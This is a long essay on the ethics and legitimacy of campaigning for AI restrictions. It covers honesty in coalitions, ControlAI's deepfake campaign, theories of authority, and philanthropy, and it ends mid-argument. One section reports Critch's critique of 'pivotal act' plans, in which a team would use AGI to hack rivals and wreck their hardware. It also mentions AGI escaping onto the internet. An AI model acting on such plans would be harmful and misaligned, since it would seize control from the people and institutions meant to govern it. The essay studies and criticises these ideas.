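*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, argues that campaigners should lead with harms that people can already see. These harms are real, so a campaign against them does some good even if it never affects superintelligence. The paper cites figures showing that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and that one in three has confided something serious to one instead of to a person.

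People can also work together for different reasons, as when a parent and a farmer want the same regulator. One reader of the essay thought the risk of extinction was massively overblown and refused to join a movement that cared only about it, but would join one that dealt with the harms already visible. There are many such potential allies. In November 2026, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

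The founder's most ambitious claim is that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law, and the main example is Britain's Online Safety Act. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful posts Instagram's algorithm had shown her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Public attention shifted from the posts to the companies that designed the system, and Parliament eventually passed an act that covered much more than Instagram or self-harm. It requires platforms to moderate content and check ages. Ministers can add priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes, without a new act. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

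The Act has also survived opposition. People evade its age checks with software that hides their location, more than half a million signed a petition to repeal it, and Wikipedia took the government to court. Parliament debated repealing the Act and refused. The founder attributes its survival to the public's concern for children, which crosses party lines, and expects that an organised public could protect AI laws in the same way.

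This is good evidence that a law's scope can widen after the event that prompted it, but weaker evidence for campaigning on one danger in order to restrict another. Molly Russell's father wanted platforms to stop harming children, and he got a law about platforms harming people. He wasn't hiding a larger worry. To help prevent extinction, a law on companion chatbots would have to expand to cover how companies train their most powerful models, which is a much bigger change. The founder replies that both kinds of law need the same mechanisms, such as incident reports and independent tests before release, but admits that nobody has yet shown this expansion will happen.

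The example should also make a cautious legislator nervous. The founder likes the Act partly because it came to address much more than the harm that prompted it. Somebody who voted for it to protect children might think that this was what went wrong. The founder does say that the public should understand what it is asking for, and a campaign that followed this advice would have to tell people about its further aims before seeking their support.

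### Restrictions aimed at the wrong target

In December 2022, artists protested against AI-generated pictures on ArtStation, and a few reportedly wanted to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Some people who feared human extinction from AI were tempted to join them, since anything that slowed AI might help. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued against this in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He had no great objection to people who allied with the artists and told them that they wanted to delay AI for a different reason. His concern was with people who would promote the artists' own policies for the sake of the delay. He thought this might be mildly dishonest, but he worried more that it would backfire.

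Barnett pointed out that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that blocking one leaves the others free to advance. Strict copyright law might leave companies with only very permissively licensed text, much of it in the public domain. A model trained on such text might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers could lose data they needed, while chips and algorithms kept improving. The law might also be hard to replace with a better one.

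Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but is best known for correcting myths about data centres, makes a similar argument about local bans. Companies refused by one county usually build in another. He cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Most of the affected buildings would run existing models for customers, while the dangerous training happens at perhaps a dozen other sites. Masley also fears that politicians who ban data centres will get credit for being tough on AI, and that voters will then see no need for a law on the models themselves.

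Both writers allow exceptions. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. Barnett wrote in 2022 that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be desperate but sensible. Four years later, many people in the field think it is at least that close, so this part of his argument has less force for them.

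A commenter who had organised climate protests gave Barnett a more practical reply. Advocates could take a well-designed proposal to the artists, explain how it would solve the artists' problem, and work with whoever said yes. Even if half of them refused, the other half would be allies. This deals with both the wrong-target problem and the honesty problem, because the artists would know what they were being offered. It would fail only if no single policy served both purposes well, and then the advocates probably shouldn't be campaigning for the artists' policy.

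### ControlAI and deepfakes

Before it began its blunt briefings about extinction, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it won the public support of 64 British legislators and built a worldwide coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". ControlAI's *Deepfakes Policy* proposed a ban "at every stage of production and distribution". Both the companies that supplied the technology and the people who made or spread the fakes would be liable.

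Awkwardly, Alfour and Leahy had published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* only two months before the deepfake campaign began. In 2026 Alfour complained in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that advocates kept finding clever reasons not to tell people about extinction. habryka replied in the comments that the campaign had been misleading. He thought it had exaggerated the problem with "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on atmosphere rather than argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI down. In his view, substantial regulation of AI because of deepfakes would obviously not be worth it if there were no risk of extinction.

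habryka didn't say which statistics he meant, but some of the campaign's numbers do deserve suspicion. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) reported that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. That means 31 times as many cases, which could be a rise from ten to 310 or from ten thousand to 310,000. The percentage alone can't tell a legislator whether the problem is large.

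Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He pointed to the arguments on its web page, which said that anyone can make a deepfake from one photograph or a ten-second voice clip, that criminals use deepfakes for fraud, and that deepfakes put people into pornography without their consent. He said most people find such pornography abhorrent and would call it a moral priority, especially if they knew of no risk of extinction. He asked habryka how serious ControlAI had made deepfakes seem, and in which passages. He said he could see why somebody would call the campaign misleading if that differed greatly from what ControlAI believed. He also invited habryka to make the cost-benefit case that habryka had offered but not yet set out.

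Even if that case is right and the ban was a bad policy, Alfour could still have been sincere about it. The charge of concealment is also weaker than habryka's guess suggests. ControlAI's *Poll Results*, a page from the same campaign, makes clear what ControlAI feared most. It reports that 86% of the British public supported a ban on non-consensual deepfakes, then turns to what it calls "much worse than this", AI executives' admission that their technology could kill everyone. It argues that government regulation of the most advanced AI would greatly reduce that risk and would also make deepfakes harder to create.

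The legislators may not have read it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they endorsed, argues from the growth of deepfakes and the harm of non-consensual sexual images. Alfour's later account doesn't help his defence much either. He wrote that ControlAI ran several short campaigns, including this one, "to get things going funding-wise", and then raised money to work on extinction. He says that during that period ControlAI saw from the inside the avoidance he now condemns. He also recommends that people in AI policy organisations mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians, and a reference to it on a polling page doesn't meet that standard.

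### Two questions to ask

Would the speaker still support this measure if they learned that superintelligence was impossible? And would the audience object if they knew about the speaker's larger worry?

Asking whether a speaker would still support a restriction if superintelligence posed no risk shows whether they believe the reason they are giving. Someone who would drop a deepfake ban if there were no risk of extinction doesn't think deepfakes justify the ban's burdens, yet is asking other people to accept those burdens because of deepfakes. Asking whether the audience would mind learning the speaker's main motive shows whether the silence matters. People campaigning for a new park won't mind if one of them mainly wants somewhere to play chess, but they will mind if one of them plans to build a hotel on it. These questions resemble Kant's test of publicity, which is meant to expose hidden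 plans, but they can also expose hidden motives.

Suppose the adviser who puts the risk of extinction at 30% supports a ban on AI companions for children. They have a teenager at home and would want the ban even without the worry about extinction. Other parents probably wouldn't mind learning that the adviser had a bigger fear, because the law would do what it appeared to do. The adviser can honestly campaign on children's safety without mentioning extinction at every meeting. But suppose the adviser has drafted the definition of "companion" to cover every general-purpose chatbot, hoping that companies will stop training them. Parents who use those chatbots for homework would have good reason to object. The adviser might also find it hard to defend such a broad definition by citing only children's safety.

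Suppose the adviser joins a town's campaign against a data centre. Telling residents that their taps will run dry, while believing that the building will use little water, is lying. Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of does this. The harder case is an adviser who quotes only accurate figures about electricity bills, but would welcome the data centre if it weren't for superintelligence. Residents who already hate the project may not care why someone is helping them. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* suggests that many residents would feel this way, since it argues that the local costs aren't the public's true objection. But an undecided resident who is weighing higher bills against tax revenue and jobs assumes that the adviser has weighed the same things and decided against the data centre, when the adviser actually decided in favour. That resident would object to being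 misled, so the adviser should either disclose this view or leave the argument about bills to people who believe it.

ControlAI's deepfake campaign falls between these two. Alfour's defence implies that he would support a ban even if superintelligence were not a concern, and habryka guesses that he wouldn't. Outsiders can't know Alfour's motives, but they can judge the proposal. Liability for companies that supply deepfake tools makes sense even to somebody who has never heard of superintelligence, so proposing it doesn't reveal a different purpose. ControlAI dropped the subject once it had money for its main concern, but a small group has to choose what to work on. Most of the 86% would probably still want the ban after learning that ControlAI also feared extinction. Some legislators, though, might not have wanted their names used to build up an organisation that would soon call for prohibiting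 superintelligence. The campaign was probably honest about the measure but not open enough with the people who endorsed it.

The election advertisements are easier to judge, because a network that praises one candidate for fighting Trump's movement and another for belonging to it can't be supporting both for the reasons it gives.

### Allies who say why they are there

Senator Sanders has argued for a data-centre moratorium on several grounds and has stated them all openly. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement his office released in February 2026, he began with land, water and electricity, said that these were not the only reasons, and went on to lost jobs and the possibility that AI will escape human control. The draft of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), written six months before the Sanders–Casar bill, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's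 warning that AI might "wipe us out". It would stop construction until Congress had passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products, protected consumers' electricity bills and let affected communities refuse a data centre. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which would not protect local water supplies and makes it clear that the bill is about more than local nuisance.

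A writer for the magazine Asterisk found it revealing that Sanders's public statement led with electricity, the environment and jobs, while the bill opened with warnings about AI itself. This ordering suggests which worries he expected to be popular. But the statement also included the fear of losing control, plainly and only a few sentences later, so nobody who read it was deceived.

Being open about one's main worry doesn't remove the strategic risk. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, whose writer also fears extinction and wants a treaty banning superintelligence, credits Sanders with naming the right dangers but expects the public to see a data centre ban as an environmental measure, whatever he says about it. If the environmental arguments then turn out to be weak, opponents could use them to discredit every later proposal to regulate AI. An advocate may therefore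 have good reason to stay out of such a coalition even if everyone in it is honest.

People can also support a campaign while saying that it has picked a lesser problem. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call the local objections legitimate and applaud people for organising. But they worry more about the wealth and political power of AI companies, which they say a focus on buildings can hide. A resident who reads the piece knows where Schneier and Sanders agree with the campaign and what else they want to discuss.

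The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes could have worked in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says that the institute launched the campaign in February 2024, with support from ControlAI and other AI organisations, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and women's rights groups. Actors have an obvious reason to stop people from copying their faces and voices, and nobody expects them to share the institute's views on superintelligence. The institute had published its call for a pause less than a year earlier, so its partners could easily have found out what else it wanted. ControlAI could have added a sentence to its statement telling supporters that it also wanted tighter control of advanced AI because it feared human extinction. A few legislators might have declined to sign. The rest could have supported the ban and opposed ControlAI's next campaign without feeling tricked.

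## Do good intentions make a restrictive policy legitimate?

An advocate can be completely open about a restriction and sincerely want to save lives, yet have no right to impose it. Similarly, a tenant has no right to padlock the neighbours' grills, even if he means well.

A good motive might help the tenant in four ways. It might excuse the tenant from blame, make the ban on grills a better rule, give the tenant the right to enforce it, or help the neighbours predict what the tenant is likely to do with the keys. A motive that helps in one of these ways can be useless in the others.

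### Blaming the person, judging the rule

Good motives work best as a partial excuse. A tenant who used a padlock because he feared a fire deserves less blame than one who used an identical padlock because he hated the neighbours' parties. But the well-meaning tenant could still have asked first, or checked whether a grill had ever set fire to the building.

Motives matter much less to whether the rule itself is legitimate. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses a case from Judith Thomson. A patient dying in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve the pain, even though it will also be fatal. The doctor on duty dislikes the patient and looks forward to the death. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but it doesn't mean the patient should have to wait for a kinder one.

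Scanlon thinks people confuse deciding whether to do something with criticising the decision afterwards. The decision should rest on the reasons for and against the act, though a critic may also consider what the person was thinking. If a commander proposes bombing a munitions factory near some houses, the prime minister should ask whether the factory is a military target and whether the civilian deaths would be proportionate. It would be odd to reply that the answer depends entirely on the commander's intentions.

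Legislators voting on a law about AI incident reports are in the prime minister's position. If a company supports the law only because it will burden a smaller rival, the company deserves criticism, but that motive doesn't make the law worse. Likewise, a sincere fear of extinction doesn't improve a badly drafted law. The copyright rules that Barnett warned about would have been just as likely to backfire if everyone promoting them had wanted to save humanity.

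A hospital short of medicine may use it to save five patients rather than one, but it may not withhold medicine from one patient so that his organs can save five others. Scanlon explains this difference without mentioning the staff's aims, although it seems to count against him because the obvious explanation is that they would be aiming at the patient's death. On his account, the staff owe the patient treatment, and other people's need for his organs isn't an exception to that duty, because people have a special claim over their own bodies. He works out such exceptions by asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who wants to override other people's rights to prevent extinction would have to defend that exception in the same way, however sincere they are.

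Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. If you tell a friend your plans for winning an election, and the friend secretly intends to run against you, the friend should stop you from saying more. The friend would wrong you by letting you carry on under a false assumption. Legislators who endorsed ControlAI's deepfake ban without knowing what else it wanted could make a similar complaint.

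Hallvard Lillehammer thinks the intention behind an act can make it wrong. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010), a review of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he imagines someone who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent contest. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but the speaker tells it purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that reason makes the act wrong and that no deeper explanation is needed. He says much the same about someone who demands to see your papers only because he enjoys the power.

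He may well be right, and his examples would matter if an AI inspector harassed a researcher for fun. But they show only that a bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. They give no reason to think that a good motive can make an otherwise wrong act permissible.

### "What makes you boss?"

A person can impose a good rule without having the right to impose it. The political philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing what should be done gives someone the right to be in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge is a good reason to take the doctor's advice, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule must come from something else.

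Estlund finds a model in the jury trial. If a jury acquits someone after a fair trial, other people have a duty not to punish that person privately, even if the jury was wrong. If it convicts, the jailer has a duty not to open the cell. The verdict has this force partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. People would have little reason to respect a court that tossed coins, however fair the coin. He thinks democratic laws bind people for the same reasons. The procedure doesn't have to be the most accurate one available, but it must do better than chance and be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people. (That last condition belongs to the problem of public justification.)

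On this account, AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have a strong claim to be heard, because a legislature that ignored them would be more like the court that tossed coins. But they have no claim to decide the policy themselves, and an engineer who sabotaged a lawful data centre would resemble a vigilante who punished someone after an acquittal.

The engineer might answer that Estlund allows for limits. Estlund's example of a binding but unjust law is a tax that is somewhat too high, and a law that let a company kill everyone would be far worse. This answer is reasonable, because he doesn't say exactly where the limits are. But even if such a law lost its moral force, it wouldn't follow that the engineer was the right person to act.

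In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, Estlund argued that economists who know best still don't deserve extra votes, just as Catholics wouldn't become everyone's rulers if Catholicism were true. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He has a point against anyone who thinks a majority is enough to justify authority. But Estlund had already said in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* that the claim to know best must itself be acceptable to reasonable people who disagree, including some who are mistaken. Without that requirement, any group strong enough to take power would only have to convince itself that it knew best.

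*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes Jason Brennan's argument that although knowledge may not entitle anyone to rule, ignorance may disqualify people from ruling. He concludes that the most uninformed voters shouldn't have a vote. Somebody could likewise argue that a legislature that doesn't understand superintelligence has no right to let companies build it. But that wouldn't give advocates of restriction the right to decide instead. The legislature's ignorance would be a better reason to give legislators more expert staff.

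Rule by experts also faces a practical obstacle. *Authority and Expertise* argues that following an expert helps people only if they can identify an expert more easily than they can judge the question themselves. In a diverse society, different citizens will also have reason to trust different experts. On AI, for example, a citizen who decided to obey the experts would first have to choose between those who put the risk of extinction at 30% and those who think it negligible.

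Estlund's question is just as hard for AI companies to answer. A chief executive may sincerely believe that superintelligence would cure most diseases, and may be correct, but that doesn't entitle the company to risk people's lives without their consent.

### What motives predict

The best reason to care about motives is that they help people predict what someone will do with power. Scanlon allows this too. In Lillehammer's summary, if I break a promise because I want to hurt you, my intention is evidence that I may hurt you again.

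Such predictions matter most where rules leave room for choice. An inspector enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 16 top-grade chips mainly has to count, so the inspector's views on superintelligence make little difference. But suppose the adviser who wants a worldwide halt now heads an agency that may refuse a licence to any model it considers unsafe. If a company applies with a model that has passed most of its tests but given strange answers on one, the adviser will probably refuse. Somebody who hoped to work for the company later would be more likely to approve, so legislators should want to know which kind of person they are appointing.

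California's law lets AI companies set their own danger thresholds, so it matters a great deal whether their leaders care about safety or only want to look as if they do.

A sincere motive suggests which way the adviser will lean in a close case, but it doesn't show that the adviser can read a test result, admit a mistake or resist flattery. The adviser will eventually leave, and the agency's powers will pass to someone with other motives. Even a legislature that trusts the current head may therefore want to narrow the agency's discretion, require written reasons for each refusal and allow companies to appeal.

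### C. S. Lewis on rulers who mean well

C. S. Lewis accepts that motives predict conduct, and thinks this makes some good motives more alarming. His essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* attacks the view that punishment should aim only to cure criminals or deter other people, and never to give criminals what they deserve. He expressly assumes that those who hold this view mean no harm. A robber baron may get tired or have enough money, he writes, but "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end", because their own consciences approve.

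The essay's less famous argument, about experts, bears more closely on AI. Anyone can have an opinion about whether a thief deserves ten years in prison. When English juries in the eighteenth century thought the penalties were monstrous, they refused to convict, and the law eventually changed. But if the aim is to cure the thief, only specialists can say when he is cured. His fixed sentence becomes an indefinite one that ends when they say so, and he can no longer usefully complain that it is unjust. Lewis also expected bad rulers to take over whatever powers the good ones had created. A government that found Christianity inconvenient could classify it as a disease and treat believers for it.

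The comparison with AI restrictions is imperfect. Lewis was worried about the state forcibly improving people, whereas a law that stops a company from training a dangerous model protects other people from the company. The law wouldn't try to change anyone's personality, and a company could avoid its penalties by obeying it. His complaint fits better when a restriction overrules adults about risks only to themselves.

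Lewis's point about indefinite sentences does apply to a ban on superintelligence. If the ban lasts until experts agree that it is safe to proceed, ordinary people can't tell when it should end, and the experts may never feel sure enough. The Statement on Superintelligence partly deals with this by requiring public support as well. But since the ban would end only when both conditions were met, the public could prolong it but not shorten it. A ban that expired after a fixed number of years unless the legislature renewed it would answer his objection better.

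Lewis says only that zealots "may" rule worse than thieves, and offers no evidence that they generally do. He also infers too quickly from a ruler's aim that the ruler will accept no limits. He warns that people who punish only to deter could justify framing an innocent person. But someone can believe that deterrence is the only purpose of punishment and still insist on fair trials and maximum sentences. Similarly, people who want to prevent extinction can accept limits on how they do it.

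### A plan to stop everyone else

Some people in AI safety have favoured a plan with hardly any such limits. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had met at least a dozen of them when he wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). They wanted the first team with a safe AGI to use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. People in the field call a single act that changes humanity's course a "pivotal act". The team might hack its rivals and destroy their data, send tiny robots to break their hardware, or demonstrate its capabilities and tell them to stop "or else".

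The argument, as Critch reports it, starts from the claim that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. If the first team to build AGI makes a safe one but lets other projects continue, somebody else will probably build an unsafe one, so the first team should destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the danger and agrees that somebody must stop the other projects. But he would say that "the world", rather than "the team", lets them continue, because the team isn't the only one that could act. Long before it had AGI, the team would probably have other surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

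Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't think the companies building AGI should be the ones planning to do this. Like Estlund, he can grant that a group is right about the danger and still deny that it should take charge.

He also thinks the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. The team would have to recruit people comfortable being at odds with the rest of the world, and other organisations would stop cooperating with them. As the team grew, members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Staff who left would tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies would fear an attack and race harder. If the team ever got such a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop it. The team's sincerity would make this worse,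 since rivals have more to fear from people who intend to carry out the plan.

Critch's argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions, though one reader objected that the word "intentions" made good people sound sinister and that he should have written about misguided plans. Rivals would have reason to fear a team that planned to destroy their computers, no matter how kind its members were.

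A better objection is that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. One commenter says that people who favour pivotal acts are pessimistic rather than illogical, and have usually given up on persuading governments or the United Nations to care. Events since 2022 count somewhat against that pessimism. The three state laws and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter wouldn't stop a reckless project, but they show that people outside the first team can act.

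Another commenter disliked Critch's original phrase about "legitimate global regulatory efforts". The commenter argued that saying a COVID test "isn't legitimate" blurs together complaints a critic could make separately, such as that it doesn't work or that a regulator hasn't approved it, and can become a way for important people to attack whatever they dislike. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the wording to "a broader base of consensual actors". The same objection applies to anyone who calls AI advocacy illegitimate without saying whose agreement or which procedure is missing.

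Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends that many people and institutions change the world's direction together, through many separate acts. He expects this to take more coordination and less extreme risk. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work. One commenter understood him to think that any plan strong enough to succeed would include something outside the Overton window. Yudkowsky may be right, and his own proposal, a treaty enforced by airstrikes, is outside it. But a treaty at least requires governments to agree in public, unlike a secret plan to destroy other people's hardware.

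### Seeking power without a bad motive

Most AI advocates raise money, write bills and try to get sensible people into government, with no plan to attack anyone. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), argues that outsiders have reason to be wary even of these activities.

Ngo first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, giving jobs and grants to people who share its worries, and trying to stop the release of research or model weights. He says that the people doing this needn't be selfish, and that their strategies may even be right. But it is hard for outsiders to know how far to trust their stated motives, because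 selfish people would do many of the same things.

Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do because it cares unusually strongly about results, feels unusually urgent and responsible, and concentrates on elites who think alike. A commenter asked whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society really sought less power. Ngo replied that he had written "most other advocacy groups", not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. His comparison therefore remains a plausible impression. His warning doesn't depend on it, since people can resent a group's power without comparing it with other groups' power.

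Ngo's second claim is that the world has strong defences against groups that gather power. His examples are public criticism of closed models and billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. People often judge a policy by who gains power from it and ignore the argument for it. Ngo thinks this is sensible, because people who want power can usually find a good argument for having it. He doesn't want advocates to put avoiding criticism above everything else, but he warns that criticism damages their reputation over time and encourages them to see the world as "us vs them".

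It is hard to tell how much of this backlash comes from the community's power and how much from its policies. In the comments, Ngo argued that attacks on open-source AI had helped turn accelerationism from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. Someone replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any rule that slowed it down. If so, the advocates would have faced this fight even with less power, unless they dropped the rule.

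Ngo's third claim is that strategies based on gaining power will become riskier. People who took AGI seriously early may become very powerful if AI keeps growing in importance. But as more people realise that controlling AI is a form of power, the fight for control will attract people who are extremely good at winning such fights. The rival election networks of 2026 suggest that he was right.

Ngo recommends two remedies, legitimacy and competence. To build legitimacy, advocates can inform the public and help create safeguards against any group becoming too powerful. On competence, they can worry less about whether decision-makers already share their fears and more about whether those people respond sensibly under pressure, since the danger should become easier for everyone to see. In a later addition, Ngo warned against thinking that it is your job to "ensure" that things go well. Anyone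 who thinks this will want to control people who might spoil the plan. Those people will resist, which makes the planner more anxious and more controlling.

In the post, Ngo recommends legitimacy because work that prioritizes it looks less like power-seeking. A group could look legitimate without having any right to rule, so this doesn't yet answer Estlund. But Ngo added in a comment that putting legitimacy first makes it harder to get your own ideas adopted when other people disagree. Accepting that sacrifice is much better evidence of good faith than a reassuring public image.

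### Replies to Ngo

Commenters quickly pointed out that Ngo's employer was trying to build the most powerful technology in history. One complained that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining far more power than any company had ever had. Ngo added a note about his job and said that people already expect companies to seek power. The commenter was right to make the comparison, because a public that worries about concentrated power should worry more about a company building AGI than about a charity that lobbies against it, though the company's ambitions don't give the charity a right to govern anyone.

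Others said that seeking influence is unavoidable. If Alice goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy, it seems silly to accuse her of seeking power. Ngo agreed about one event, but said that Alice would be seeking power if she took every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. Since he had already accepted that nobody gets anything done without some power, his advice is about how much to seek and what trade-offs to accept, but he offers no clear way to tell how much is too much.

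One commenter suggested looking at what the power a policy grants can be used for. Power that would serve almost any goal deserves more suspicion than power useful only for a narrow one, and advocates should accept limits on the future use of any power when they gain it. By this standard, an agency that can only inspect training runs above a published threshold is less worrying than one that can redefine what it controls.

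People also disagreed about whether asking a government to act counts as seeking power. One commenter said it doesn't, because the people who ask don't end up in charge. Ngo answered that most proposed AI rules would make people from the safety community the judges of which models are allowed. Whether he is right depends on who staffs the agency, and the adviser who went on to run such an agency is the case he has in mind. Advocates could reassure people by proposing only rules they would still support if their opponents enforced them.

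Some replies challenged the remedies. One commenter saw a fine line between cooperating with others and advocating only what "the Big Companies and Their Allies" find comfortable. An adviser who wanted a halt but kept quiet for fear of seeming power-hungry would cross that line and be less open. Keeping quiet would also go against Ngo's advice to inform the public, which the adviser can follow by arguing openly for a halt while leaving the decision to elected legislators.

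Another commenter thought competent leaders wouldn't be enough, because they might respond well to obvious dangers but miss the subtle one that killed everybody. He expected that people much closer to his own views would have to be in power, though with limits on what they could do. Ngo suspected that such conclusions come from bias, since people very easily convince themselves that their own side must take control. Neither could prove his point, but even if the commenter's forecast was correct, his plan would still need an answer to Estlund's question.

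A later reviewer of the post thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation. The reviewer expected the parties to split over AI as it became more important to American voters, however cooperative the advocates were. If the reviewer is right, Ngo's remedies may still make the advocates more trustworthy, but they won't prevent a partisan fight over AI.

### Generosity and control

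A commenter offered the Gates Foundation as a counterexample to Ngo's argument, since it is rich, influences technology and lobbies governments. Two political theorists think people have worried too little about such foundations.

In The Atlantic's *Against Big Philanthropy*, Rob Reich of Stanford describes big philanthropy as an exercise of power that deserves "scrutiny, not gratitude". A foundation has no voters who can remove its leaders or customers who can take their business elsewhere. It can reveal very little about its work, and it receives tax breaks for following its donor's wishes, even after the donor has died. Americans once found this alarming. When John D. Rockefeller wanted to create his foundation, William Howard Taft called the legislation "a bill to incorporate Mr. Rockefeller".

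Emma Saunders-Hastings assumes that donors mean well and often do good. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she gives the example of American states applying for federal education money. The Gates Foundation offered to help pay for their applications if they showed that they shared its priorities for school reform. The officials wanted more money for schools, and perhaps nobody involved was selfish, but rich people still gained influence over a decision that she thinks should belong to voters.

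Her other objection is that gifts can be paternalistic even when nobody is forced to accept them. In a review that shares its title with her book, *Private virtues, public vices*, Boesch (2024) describes one of her examples, a scholarship for students who agree to obey a curfew and not drink alcohol. Students can turn it down, but the conditions imply that they can't be trusted to run their own lives. Boesch doubts that this is always insulting, because the donor may sincerely believe, from experience, that these rules make for a better education. His point is fair, but it concerns the donor's attitude and doesn't answer her objection to private control of public decisions.

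That objection is the more relevant one to campaigns for AI restrictions, which depend heavily on donations. Most of the people a restriction would bind didn't donate to the campaign and have no say in how it spends its money. Small donations don't automatically solve this. Saunders-Hastings thinks a lot depends on whether the donors are also the people affected.

Neither theorist wants to abolish philanthropy. Reich, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, defends foundations that pay for long-term experiments in social policy, which governments and businesses tend to avoid. This defence fits research into how to test AI systems better than it fits a campaign to pass a particular law, which tries to settle public policy rather than discover what works. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that his view of accountability is too formal.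 Federal judges don't face voters either, yet the Supreme Court is known to respond to public opinion. Foundations may also care what people think, but citizens who dislike a foundation still can't vote against it.

According to Boesch, Saunders-Hastings accepts that elite donations can be a "countervailing force" against more powerful undemocratic influences. This exception helps AI advocates. AI companies have far more money than the charities that want to restrict them, so donors who fund the case for restriction may leave the public with more real choice. The exception would be harder to claim for a donor who paid a regulator's staff on condition that they refused licences, because that donor would be taking over a public decision, whatever the companies were doing.

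She also suggests limiting tax deductions to gifts without conditions. Rich people could still choose whom to support, but they would find it harder to direct the work afterwards. A donor who feared extinction could pay for an independent institute to test AI models and leave its staff free to report that a model was safe.

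## Can people be restricted because of a risk that many of them doubt?

Suppose a programmer downloads open AI models and adapts them at home for local shops. A legislature that fears human extinction bans the publication of new model weights, and the programmer loses part of their income. The programmer has read the arguments and puts the chance of extinction at about one in a million. The legislature had the authority to pass the law, and the law's supporters meant well, but the programmer can still object to losing income because of a belief that many sensible people don't share.

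### Reasons that other people could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when such a complaint is fair. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he begins with the fact that free people who reason carefully go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the purpose of life. Yet they live under one government, which can imprison them. Under Rawls's version of the public justification requirement, citizens should use this power over one another only on grounds that all of them could reasonably be expected to accept.

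A government that met the requirement wouldn't ban pork on the grounds that a religion forbids it, since people of other faiths could reasonably reject that reason. It could ban the sale of pork that carries a dangerous parasite, because anyone can examine the evidence. A butcher who refuses to believe in parasites couldn't block the ban, because the requirement concerns what people could reasonably accept and his refusal is unreasonable.

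The programmer's doubt is harder to classify than the butcher's. Rawls thought arguments about basic political questions should rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. He excluded disputed economic theories as well as religious doctrines. A forecast about superintelligence looks more like a disputed economic theory than the biology of parasites.

Rawls applied the requirement most strictly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, such as who may vote or speak, and allowed more freedom in arguing for ordinary laws. A duty to report AI incidents is an ordinary law, but a treaty that stopped scientists from publishing research, as the draft by Yudkowsky's colleagues would, affects a basic liberty and would need a much better public case.

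### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this idea against proposals to restrict AI. They argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If officials act on a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, they must be able to explain the 10% to the public, so the forecaster must be able to explain it to the officials. A good explanation matters even more when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people, as it would on the programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts for their own purposes.

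They think a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

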